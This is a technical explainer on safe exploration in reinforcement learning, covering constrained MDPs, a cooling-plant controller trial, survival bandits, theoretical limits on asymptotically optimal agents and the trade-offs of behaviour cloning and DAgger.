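# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning when a violation stops deployment, and the trade-off with imitating past behaviour

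## Exploration, constraints and the policy already in use

Safe exploration is the problem of how a reinforcement learning agent can try unfamiliar behaviour without breaking the constraints its users have set. The agent is a program that acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward reflects only the action the agent took, not the ones it passed over, so an agent that always repeats its usual actions cannot discover better ones. A bad experiment in a video game loses a few points, but in a hospital, a power grid or an occupied building it can do real damage, and the operator may respond by taking the agent out of service, which also ends its learning. Training the agent to imitate behaviour that people already accept avoids much of this risk but also gives up much of the improvement.

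### A controller for a cooling plant

Most of the vocabulary here comes from a real case. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-management supplier Trane used an agent to control the chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning, at a university campus and a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic.

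Every five minutes the agent read the state, a list of 50 sensor values such as temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine was running. It then chose an action, a list of 12 settings that fixed target values for the equipment and switched machines on or off. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over the five minutes, so lower consumption scored higher. A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which an agent chooses an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, which is only roughly true when the state is 50 sensor readings from a large building.

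The agent also had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The software could guarantee the action constraints by discarding any setting outside the limits. The sensor readings depended on how the building responded, so the agent had to predict whether they would stay within bounds, and the building managers tolerated small violations of these constraints.

Before the experiments, a hand-written set of rules called the Sequence of Operations ran each plant. In three-month trials, the agent and the rules ran the plants on alternate days. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy than the rules on the campus and 13 per cent less in the commercial complex. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as evidence from two live field experiments, not from a lasting rollout, which seems right.

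### Why the best-looking action is not enough

Regret is the reward an agent loses while it learns. It equals the reward the best permitted policy would have collected over a period, minus the expected reward from the agent's own choices. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a two-action example in which regret can grow without limit. The first action always earns 1/2. The second earns 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 3/4. The agent tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far.

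The single trial of the second setting earns 0 with probability 1/4. The averages are then 1/2 and 0, so the agent takes the first setting. That setting always earns 1/2, so the agent never tries the second setting again, and its estimate for the second stays at 0. The agent loses 1/4 in reward per round on average, or 250 over a thousand rounds. (The chance of getting stuck is somewhat above 1/4, since a success followed by two failures would also pull the second average below 1/2.) More data does not help, because all of it is about the first setting. If the agent could see in every round what both settings would have earned, it would soon correct the error.

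The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule: with a small probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one that looks best. A more efficient method computes the highest average reward still compatible with the data for each action, and takes the action with the highest figure. Over T rounds, regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3 for a well-tuned ε-greedy agent and roughly as the square root of T for the second method, so in both cases the regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that when there are very many actions, an agent can do well without deliberate exploration by always taking the action that looks best, since other good actions remain after a few unlucky trials.

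Neither random choice nor the optimistic method accounts for danger, and the optimistic method favours actions whose results are uncertain. Luo and colleagues' cooling agent combined optimism with a filter. It first discarded every candidate action whose predicted sensor readings, with a margin added for uncertainty, would break a constraint. The filter could still let through an unsafe action if a prediction was wrong by more than the margin. Among the remaining actions, the agent usually preferred those whose energy use it could predict confidently, but occasionally preferred uncertain ones in order to learn.

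### A cost budget, and three readings of "safe"

The standard way to write constraints into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Alongside the reward r, each step now carries a safety cost c, and the agent has to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over all the ways a run can turn out, γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and d is the cost budget, the largest expected safety cost a policy may incur. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation for heating a simulated house, where the reward is negative energy use and the cost is how many degrees the room is outside its comfort band. Some papers, including *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leave out the discount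 and cap the expected total cost.

The E in the constraint means that the limit applies to an average, which allows bad days as long as good ones offset them. Suppose controller A spends no five-minute steps outside the comfort band on nine days out of ten and 20 on the tenth, while controller B spends two outside it every day. Both average two a day, so a limit on the average that allows B also allows A.

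| Reading of "safe" | Example of a requirement | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | At most 2 steps a day outside the band, in expectation | Meets it | Meets it |
| With high probability | No step outside the band on at least 90% of days | Meets it | Fails |
| Never | No step outside the band on any day | Fails | Fails |

The CMDP constraint does not distinguish between A and B. But if one violation gets a controller switched off, B is switched off on its first day, while A lasts ten days on average if its bad days fall at random.

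A designer can still limit the probability of a violation by limiting the expected number of violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) states that the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number. A budget of 0.1 expected violations a day therefore guarantees that at most one day in ten has a violation. This budget can be stricter than necessary, since Controller A meets the one-in-ten requirement with an expected count twenty times as large. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that a suitable choice of cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

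In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, "never" violating a constraint can mean at least two things: capping the total cost of every possible run or, more strictly, capping the cost of every single step. The strict version can be impossible to meet. In the house that Liebeskind and colleagues simulate, an episode can begin with the room already outside its temperature band, and the heating system cannot cool, so no controller can achieve zero violations. They approximate the hard constraint with a very large penalty weight. Luo and colleagues had a similar difficulty in real buildings, where they could not guarantee limits on future sensor readings and found it very hard to get the people in charge to name a price for breaking one.

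### Safe at the end, or safe on the way

A constraint can apply to the policy an agent finally learns, or to everything the agent does while learning it. Judging only the final policy misses the difference between an agent that broke no constraint in training and one that reached the same faultless policy after 500 violations in 100,000 steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore also reports the cost rate, which is the total safety cost of training divided by the number of training steps. If each violation costs 1, the two agents have cost rates of 0 and 0.005. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a stricter setting, in which the constraints must hold with probability one even during training.

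Most well-known algorithms for CMDPs are designed to produce a final policy that satisfies the constraint, and Mestres and colleagues note that they generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. For their own method, they prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by at most a small margin. This margin shrinks as the agent collects more trial runs per update and as its estimates become less biased. Violations can still occur during training under such a guarantee, because the limit may itself be a probability. An agent that stays within a 1 per cent chance of collision per episode may still collide about five times in 500 episodes.

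How much this matters depends on where the learning happens. Mestres and colleagues trained the policies for their humanoid robot and small drone in simulation, then transferred them to the hardware without further training, so a fall during learning wasted only computing time. Luo and colleagues had no sufficiently accurate simulator of their chiller plants, so their agent learned while controlling the real plants, with people in the building, and the two standards were equivalent in its case. Many disagreements about safe exploration come from this difference. A method that reaches an excellent policy after several hundred violations is a success if only the final policy counts, but it is useless if the first violation ends the agent's deployment and therefore all later reward.

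### The policy already in use

Before an agent is trained, there is usually a policy already doing the job, or a record of how people did it. Users accept the risk of this reference policy, but that doesn't mean it is safe. At one of the cooling sites, the hand-written rules broke the stated limits on sensor readings about as often as the agent did, partly because the engineers had set some of those limits too tightly.

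Imitation means training a new policy to reproduce recorded behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning, with the recorded state as the input and the recorded action as the correct answer. If operators ran one chiller on 80 of 100 similar mornings and two chillers on the other 20, the clone learns to choose one chiller with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2. An exact clone of Trane's rules would have saved no energy, because it would have run the equipment in the same way.

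Researchers use two related quantities to measure how far a new policy departs from the reference policy. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the new policy takes an action divided by the probability that the reference policy takes it. Suppose the reference policy runs one chiller with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2, while the new policy chooses between them with equal probability. The ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for one chiller and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for two. Researchers can use these ratios to estimate the new policy's violation rate from old data. If one of the 20 mornings with two chillers ended in a violation and none of the other 80 did, the reference policy's violation rate was 1 per cent, and the estimate for the new policy is 2.5 per cent. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over the actions the new policy would take. Here it is 0.5 × ln 0.625 +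 0.5 × ln 2.5, or about 0.22. It is zero only when the two policies are identical, and it depends on which policy is the reference. Swapping them in this example gives about 0.19.

These measures fail for actions the reference policy never takes, because the ratio then divides by zero. Trane's rules were deterministic, and many settings never changed in the log, which covered less than a year. When Luo and colleagues trained a model on the log, it often predicted energy use from the state alone. This fitted the log well but was useless for choosing between actions. They came to favour the data their own agent generated, although it produced only about 300 samples a day, because it covered a wide range of actions. So the log that best documents acceptable behaviour may contain almost no information about the alternatives.

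### How researchers posed the problem in 2016 and 2017

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They observed that common exploration rules, such as ε-greedy, do nothing to avoid dangerous actions. Engineers can program around a few known dangers, for instance by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but nobody can list every danger for an agent that runs a power grid. Their suggested remedies included building a baseline policy from demonstrations and limiting how far exploration can depart from it, allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, and referring risky actions to a human.

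A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turned the problem into a test. A robot that is not waterproof has to cross a small island, drawn as a grid, to reach a goal. At each step it receives its distance to the nearest water, which must stay above zero "even during learning". The researchers trained two general-purpose learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times because neither had a way to use the distance signal. Each time the robot broke, the episode ended and the simulation supplied another robot. The result is a baseline for algorithms that ignore constraints, but it no longer describes the field, which has many algorithms built around explicit constraints.

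The main positions still differ on how much an agent must know about an untried action before taking it in deployment. Advocates of imitation want the action to appear already in the record of past behaviour. Some designers permit limited departures from the reference policy, or accept some violations as long as their expected cost stays within a set limit. Stricter designers ask for evidence before each step that it will not break any constraint. Others let the agent act on less knowledge if a fallback policy or a human mentor can take over in time.

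## What a forced stop changes

The usual guarantee for a learning agent is that its regret per round shrinks towards zero. This depends on the agent never losing much reward from a single mistake. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, an agent that tries each of 100 actions once loses at most 100 in reward, and it can use what it has learned for the rest of the run. If a violation ends the run, an agent that tries an action and causes a violation loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards.

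### Recoverable mistakes and traps

In a Markov decision process, one bad action could cause a large total loss even when rewards are bounded, because it could lead to a state where every later reward is poor. Theorists usually rule this out with one of two assumptions. The first is that the environment regularly returns to its starting state, as the island simulation did when it supplied a new robot after each fall into the water. The second is that the agent can reach any state from any other under some policy, a property often called ergodicity. A trap is a set of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Permanent removal from service is a trap for a controller, but a temporary stop is not.

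*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If the two rewards are 1 and 0, an agent that guesses loses T/2 on average over T rounds. A longer run does not help, because the agent makes the choice only once. Any guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Researchers assume that mistakes are recoverable, that the agent knows enough beforehand to avoid disaster, or that it can ask for help.

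Some measures of success also rest on the assumption that mistakes are recoverable. Some researchers compare the agent with the best policy available from its present state, regardless of how it got there. By this standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since all its actions now earn the same low reward. Plaut and colleagues consider the standard unsuitable for high-stakes uses, which seems right when the mistake is a fatal crash.

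The difficulty remains even when an agent is cautious. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that sees an input in each round and either follows an existing policy or does nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0 and gives no information about what acting would have earned. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Because acting on similar inputs earns similar rewards, an agent can learn safely by starting with familiar inputs and gradually moving to less familiar ones.

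This fails when every input is unfamiliar. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 rounds, and acting earns either 1 every time or −999 every time. Acting once to find out loses 999 in the bad case, while never acting forgoes 1,000 in the good case. Liaw and Plaut use an example of this form to prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, when all inputs are this unfamiliar. They also prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. This second result requires inputs so widely spread that their average distance from familiar ones is infinite, which is unlikely in most real systems. The loss from a forced stop is finite, but it grows with the length of the deployment it cuts short, and that growth is enough to invalidate the usual guarantees.

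### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a user wants 95 per cent confidence that a new policy violates a constraint in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. If the trials are independent, a policy with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent gets through n of them without a violation with probability 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299, so the user needs 299 trials without a violation. If the first violation takes the agent out of service, about 95 per cent of policies with a true rate of 1 per cent never finish the test, and their first violation comes, on average, at about the 84th trial.

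Losing those policies may be acceptable, since they do not meet the standard, but the test also removes good ones. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the user's limit, has a probability of 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74 per cent, of completing 299 trials without a violation. About one in four such policies is therefore stopped before the user has enough evidence to approve it.

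If violations do not end the run, the evaluator can use a more forgiving test, such as accepting a policy that has at most one violation in 473 trials. This test gives the same confidence, and the policy with a violation rate of 0.1 per cent passes it about 92 per cent of the time. A forced stop rules this test out because it allows no trials after the first violation.

The problem compounds when the agent keeps learning, because a clean record is direct evidence only about the policy that produced it. Suppose an agent makes ten improvements and tests each new policy for 299 trials. If every policy has a true violation rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability of completing all ten tests without a violation is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. Each policy is well below the limit, but the small risk in each trial accumulates over 2,990 trials. Likelihood ratios can carry some evidence over from one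 policy to the next, as long as the new policy's actions are common enough in the old data.

The number of trials needed without a violation is roughly 3 divided by the tolerated violation rate, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials and a limit of 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000. A reference policy that has run for years may already have completed that many, but a new policy has to complete them when any violation would stop its deployment.

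### Gambler's ruin

Many operators tolerate some losses and intervene only when the total becomes too large. The classic model is a gambler who starts with B units of money, wins or loses one unit each round, and has to leave when the money is gone. Suppose the gambler wins 60 per cent of the time, for an average gain of 0.2 units per round.

Let q be the probability that the gambler's money ever falls one unit below its present level. The first round is a loss with probability 0.4, and then this has already happened. Otherwise the first round is a win, and the money has to fall by two units from its new level, which has probability q². So

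q = 0.4 + 0.6q².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the right one because wins are more likely than losses. To lose everything, the gambler has to fall by one unit B times, so the probability of ruin is (2/3) to the power B, or about 13 per cent at B = 5. In general, the probability of ruin is (probability of a loss ÷ probability of a win) to the power B, or 1 if losses are at least as likely as wins.

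The gambler in this example plays a favourable game, makes no mistakes and has nothing to learn, but is still ruined in about one case in eight. Ruin usually happens early, after 25 rounds on average for a gambler who starts with five units. A gambler who is still playing after 1,000 rounds usually holds around 200 units and is very unlikely to be ruined. This timing is bad for a learning agent, which knows least and has most reason to explore in the early rounds.

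### The survival bandit

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, add learning to this model. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among K actions, or arms, whose average rewards are unknown to the agent. In the survival version the agent starts with a budget B, and each reward, which lies between −1 and 1, is added to it. The run ends after T rounds or when the budget reaches zero, whichever comes first. The time of ruin, τ, is the first round t at which

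B + X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₜ ≤ 0,

where Xₜ is the reward in round t. Their main example is a medical trial in which an ethics committee sets B before the first patient receives treatment. B is small compared with T, because the committee wants few patients to suffer in a trial that may help many.

The expected total reward has one part for runs that survive and one for runs that end in ruin. If rewards and budget are whole numbers, a ruined run always has a total of exactly −B, so

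expected reward = P(no ruin) × (average total without ruin) − P(ruin) × B.

When T is large, the last term hardly matters, and the total is close to the probability of survival times the reward an agent would earn with no budget rule. An agent can therefore fall short by earning less than it should while it survives, which is ordinary regret, or by being ruined more often than necessary. With B = 5 and T = 10,000, an agent that always plays the arm that wins 60 per cent of the time collects about 1,740 on average, compared with 2,000 if it could not be ruined. Each additional percentage point in the probability of ruin lowers the average reward by about 20 over 10,000 rounds and by about 2,000 over a million.

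This is why no policy can have sublinear survival regret, the shortfall measured against other policies that face the same risk of ruin. Suppose there is a second arm that wins only 40 per cent of the time, and the agent plays it once, in the first round, before playing the good arm forever. The probability of ruin rises from 13.2 to 15.4 per cent, because the first round is now more likely to leave the agent with 4 units than with 6. In an ordinary bandit, this mistake reduces expected total reward by 0.4, the difference between the two arms' averages, however long the run. Here it reduces it by about 44 over 10,000 rounds and 4,400 over a million.

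The agent cannot avoid the risk of that first mistake. Under any policy, there is at least one of the K arms that the agent chooses first with probability at most 1/K, and that arm may be the good one. Riou and colleagues show that the agent's regret is then proportional to T, even if it identifies the best arm right after the first round.

#### The least possible ruin

Since no policy is best for every set of arms, Riou and colleagues look for policies that are Pareto-optimal: any rival that does better on some set of arms does worse on another. They begin with ruin alone, for rewards of −1, 0 and 1. Divide the budget among the arms in any fixed proportions, so that arm k receives a share Bₖ. Let rₖ be the arm's probability of a loss divided by its probability of a win, or 1 if that ratio is larger than 1. The lower bound on the probability of ruin is

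r₁^B₁ × r₂^B₂ × … × r_K^B_K.

This is the probability, by the gambler's-ruin formula, that every arm would use up its share if played on its own. A policy can fall below this probability for some arms only if it exceeds it for others.

With one arm that wins 60 per cent of the time and one that wins 40 per cent, the bad arm is certain to use up its share in the end, so only the good arm's share protects the agent. An equal split halves the effective budget:

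| Budget | Ruin if the agent knows the good arm | Ruin with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 44% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 1.7% |

An agent could instead bet on the first arm by giving it 8 of the 10 units. The chance of ruin is then 4 per cent if the first arm is the good one and 44 per cent if it is not. This bet is reasonable if the designer has good evidence about the arms, which a record of past behaviour can supply.

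The bound assumes that every arm can produce a loss. If even one arm never does and the budget is larger than K − 1, the agent can avoid ruin altogether by dropping each arm after its first loss.

#### A policy that explores more as its budget grows

Any policy that plays an arm only while that arm's share lasts meets the lower bound. Riou and colleagues call these policies EXPLOIT. Their weakness is that bad luck can use up a good arm's share. Suppose each arm's share is 5 units and the agent first plays the arm that wins 60 per cent of the time. It has a 13 per cent chance of having to drop that arm. If the other arm wins 55 per cent of the time, the agent may then earn half of what it could for the rest of a long run.

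Their solution, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, begins in the same cautious way and uses the optimistic rule from ordinary bandits to choose among the arms that still have some of their share. Each time the budget passes a further multiple of nB², where n is a number fixed in advance, the agent divides the larger budget among all the arms, giving each a new chance. If n is the logarithm of T, the policy is Pareto-optimal for total reward. This result requires the agent to know T beforehand and is proved only for rewards of −1, 0 and 1. The authors conjecture that it extends to all rewards between −1 and 1.

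The test of the method used three arms, a starting budget of 9 and 20,000 rounds. The first arm had the highest average reward, 0.1, but an agent that played only this arm would be ruined 13 per cent of the time. The second arm averaged 0.05, and playing only it would lead to ruin just 0.2 per cent of the time, because its reward was usually 0. The third had a negative average reward. A good agent should therefore build up its budget on the second arm and then switch to the first, a plan that ordinary bandit algorithms are not designed to find.

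In 200 simulated runs, the new policy was ruined in 4.5 per cent, the plain EXPLOIT version in 5.5 per cent, the standard optimistic rule in 10 per cent and Thompson sampling in 30 per cent. Thompson sampling, a popular method, draws a random guess about the arms from the agent's current estimates and plays whichever arm is best under that guess. Its ruin rate is too high to be chance. The gap between 4.5 and 5.5 per cent is only two runs out of 200, so it is not evidence that the new policy is safer than plain EXPLOIT. Both results are consistent with the lower bound for an equal split, which is 6.4 per cent here. The new policy earned more reward because plain EXPLOIT often stayed with an inferior arm until the end.

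Manome, Shinohara and Chung (2023), in *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages*, found the same weakness in a larger problem. One arm won 55 per cent of the time, each of the other 127 won 45 per cent, and the agent started with 1,280 units. An agent that knew the good arm would almost never be ruined, so nearly all the ruin came from searching for it. Thompson sampling, which does very well in ordinary bandit problems, had a low survival rate. Their modification of the optimistic rule survived more often than the other methods they tested, though they offer no theoretical guarantee for it.

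### Agents that have to try everything

The survival bandit still assumes that the arms never change and that the agent can see its budget. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) removes almost all such assumptions. Its agent may face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones with traps, rules that change over time and no resets.

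The performance standard is strong asymptotic optimality. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its future rewards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value attainable from its current situation shrinks to zero with probability 1. An agent in a trap can therefore count as successful. This standard is much weaker than sublinear regret measured from the start, which makes it more surprising that meeting it dooms an agent.

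The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", which is that the agent's value does not approach 1. This rules out near-maximal reward forever, but allows occasional maximal rewards, even infinitely many. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which it is inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action would cause it with at least a certain positive probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

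The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a certain situation keeps recurring and that the agent tries some course of action in it only a finite number of times, say seven. A second environment could be identical to the true one except that the eighth attempt leads to maximal reward forever. A computer could calculate this environment's probabilities too, so the agent has to become optimal in it. But the two environments look the same until the eighth attempt, which the agent never makes. In the second environment, the best available value is therefore 1 whenever the situation recurs, while the agent's own value does not approach 1, which contradicts the guarantee.

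The agent therefore has to try every computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of these has at least probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. If ε is 1 per cent, the chance of surviving 299 attempts is at most about 5 per cent. Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker version of this result for agents that become optimal only on average over time, a class that includes a form of Thompson sampling.

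One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and sensibly never tried, so he could not rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to try jumping, and keep trying for as long as it remained able to.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The result assumes that the agent must be optimal in every computable environment. A designer who knows that no chiller setting produces endless maximal reward can exclude environments where one does, and the proof then fails. An agent with a more modest goal, such as matching an existing policy, also does not need to try everything. Cohen and colleagues propose such an agent, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

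An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior (its initial probabilities for different environments) can stop exploring, even if the prior allows for every computable environment. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 1/2. A second action earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but with probability 1/2 that time never comes. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still earns 0, however, the probability that it will never earn 1 has risen to 102/103, and further attempts would lose more reward on average than they gain. The agent therefore stops trying the second action and may miss a permanent reward. It is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it, and its behaviour seems sensible.

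The theorem also sets no timescale for "eventually", so an agent could run for a ten-year deployment without harm and still satisfy it. Incapacity is not always bad, either. Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. If the event is a constraint violation, engineers may deliberately make it inaccessible by removing every action that could cause one. The theorem is then satisfied from the first step, and the agent is free to try all the remaining actions.

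## The case for imitating past behaviour, and its limits

If one failed experiment can end a deployment, the most direct safeguard is to avoid experimenting. An imitating agent learns from a log of what people or an earlier controller did, so it never has to try an action to find out what happens. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation is often preferable to reinforcement learning for this reason, and that it tends to need less data and train more stably.

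Imitation also lets developers draw on the reference policy's record of harm from its years of service. That record would apply fully to an exact copy, and it mostly applies to a close one. If the copy behaves differently from the reference policy in at most one run in 100, its violation rate per run can be at most one percentage point higher. But the record covers only the conditions in which the reference policy ran and the harms that somebody wrote down.

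The third advantage is that nobody has to write a reward function. People can often demonstrate a task, such as grasping an object with a robot arm, more easily than they can score it. The managers of the cooling plants would struggle to set a numerical penalty for breaking a temperature limit, but they could see from a log of their operators' choices how the operators traded energy against comfort.

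### How behaviour cloning works

The designer records n runs of the demonstrator to supply training examples and chooses a family of candidate policies, such as all the settings of a neural network's weights. A training algorithm then searches the family for the policy with the lowest loss on those examples, and the designer deploys that policy.

The usual loss is the logarithmic one: for each example, minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. On the earlier log of 80 mornings with one chiller and 20 with two, a policy that runs one chiller with probability p has a total loss of

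−80 ln p − 20 ln(1 − p).

This loss is 69.3 at p = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 50.0 at p = 0.8, the operators' frequency. At p = 1 it is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to an action the operators took. An older loss counts the examples on which the policy and the log differ. Neither loss accounts for consequences, so a departure from the log that wastes a little power counts as much as one that causes a violation.

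### How small errors compound

Supervised learning assumes that future inputs will resemble the training data. This assumption can fail for a policy trained to imitate past behaviour, because its actions help determine its next inputs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors then compound, and derived a regret bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

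Suppose a run lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and that in the states the demonstrator visits the clone picks a different action with probability ε. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar states. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε. After that mistake it may be in a state unlike any in the log, where nothing limits its errors, and it can lose up to 1 on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps, counting step t itself. Adding up over all the steps,

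extra cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as T²ε, which also holds when the error rate averages ε over the run but is higher early on. They point out that this quadratic growth does occur in some problems.

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. With ε = 0.001, it would average 0.29 steps a day in error if each mistake lasted only one step. If it never recovered from a mistake, it would average 38 steps in error over one day and 138 over two.

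### DAgger and what it asks of the expert

Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A linear controller learned to predict a human driver's joystick position from a 25-by-19-pixel image. The clone kept falling off the track, and training on more human laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the log contained no examples of what to do right next to one.

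Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert drives a lap and a clone learns from it. The clone then drives a lap, and the expert labels each image from that lap with the steering they would have chosen. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new clone on the whole set and repeats the cycle. Each lap gave about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

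A policy that follows the clone for t steps and then hands control to the expert shows why this helps. Raising t from 0 to T turns the expert into the clone one step at a time. Each change adds cost only if the two disagree at that step, and it then adds at most u, the largest extra cost of a single wrong action when the expert acts from then on. If the clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that *the clone* visits, the total extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of three steps, the bound for the 288-step day falls from T²ε = 83 to uTε = 0.86.

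A forced stop undoes this gain. If one wrong action can lead to permanent removal, even a perfect expert cannot recover from it, so u can be as large as T and the bound is T²ε again.

DAgger also needs an expert who stays available for many rounds, roughly in proportion to uT in the theory, and who can judge the right action in situations they would never have got into themselves. Meanwhile, the early clones have to drive while they are still bad at it. When the kart fell, the game put it back in the middle of the track, but a real operator might have ended the training there. The algorithm can let the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. DAgger therefore loses much of the appeal of imitation, which was that nobody had to run an untested policy.

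### Later theory: better news for discrete actions, worse for continuous ones

Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic. The older argument multiplies the error rate per step by T, which allows for every mistake falling in a different run. In 1,000 runs of 288 steps, an error rate of 0.001 produces about 288 mistakes. These could affect 288 runs, or only a handful if they cluster. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of runs that contain any mistake. The logarithmic loss suits this because its sum over a run measures how probable the whole sequence of recorded actions is under the policy.

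Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic and is one of N candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded runs and R is the largest total reward in a run. The length of the run does not appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

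A safety constraint fits this formula if a run earns 1 when it contains no violation and 0 otherwise, so that R = 1. With a million candidate policies and 95 per cent confidence, n recorded runs bound the added probability of a violation at 140/n. About 14,000 runs guarantee an increase of at most one percentage point. Cloned policies may do much better than the bound in practice, but a short log isn't enough to guarantee such a small increase.

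The result has conditions. The policy must share its parameters across steps, as nearly all practical systems do. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall may shrink only with the square root of n. If the family of candidates does not include the demonstrator, a penalty that grows with the length of the run can return. This is probably why the kart result does not contradict the theorem, since a linear function of 475 pixels is unlikely to reproduce a human driver. Foster and colleagues prove that, when these conditions hold, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on plain cloning for every family of policies.

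They tested the prediction by cloning trained agents over runs of different lengths. The shortfall did not grow with the length of the run for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did for a task of closing open brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex policy.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that this reassurance does not extend to continuous actions such as a steering angle or a valve position. A clone can exactly match a discrete action such as "one chiller", but if the demonstrator opens a valve to 37.2 per cent, the clone will open it to about 37.2001 per cent. If every difference counts as a mistake, the clone is wrong at almost every step, so the bound on the share of runs with a mistake is no longer useful, and what matters is whether small errors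 grow.

In a simplified version of the argument, the state is a single number that the demonstrator always keeps at 0. The clone may be controlling either of two machines. At each step, one multiplies a disturbance x by 1.1 and the other multiplies it by −1.1, and any correction from the clone is then added. The log contains only zeros, so the clone cannot learn from it which machine it is controlling. Subtracting 1.1x removes the disturbance at once in the first machine but turns it into −2.2x in the second. With no correction, the disturbance grows in size by 10 per cent a step in both. No fixed proportional correction keeps the growth below 10 per cent in both machines, and at that rate an error of 0.0001 exceeds 1 within 100 steps.

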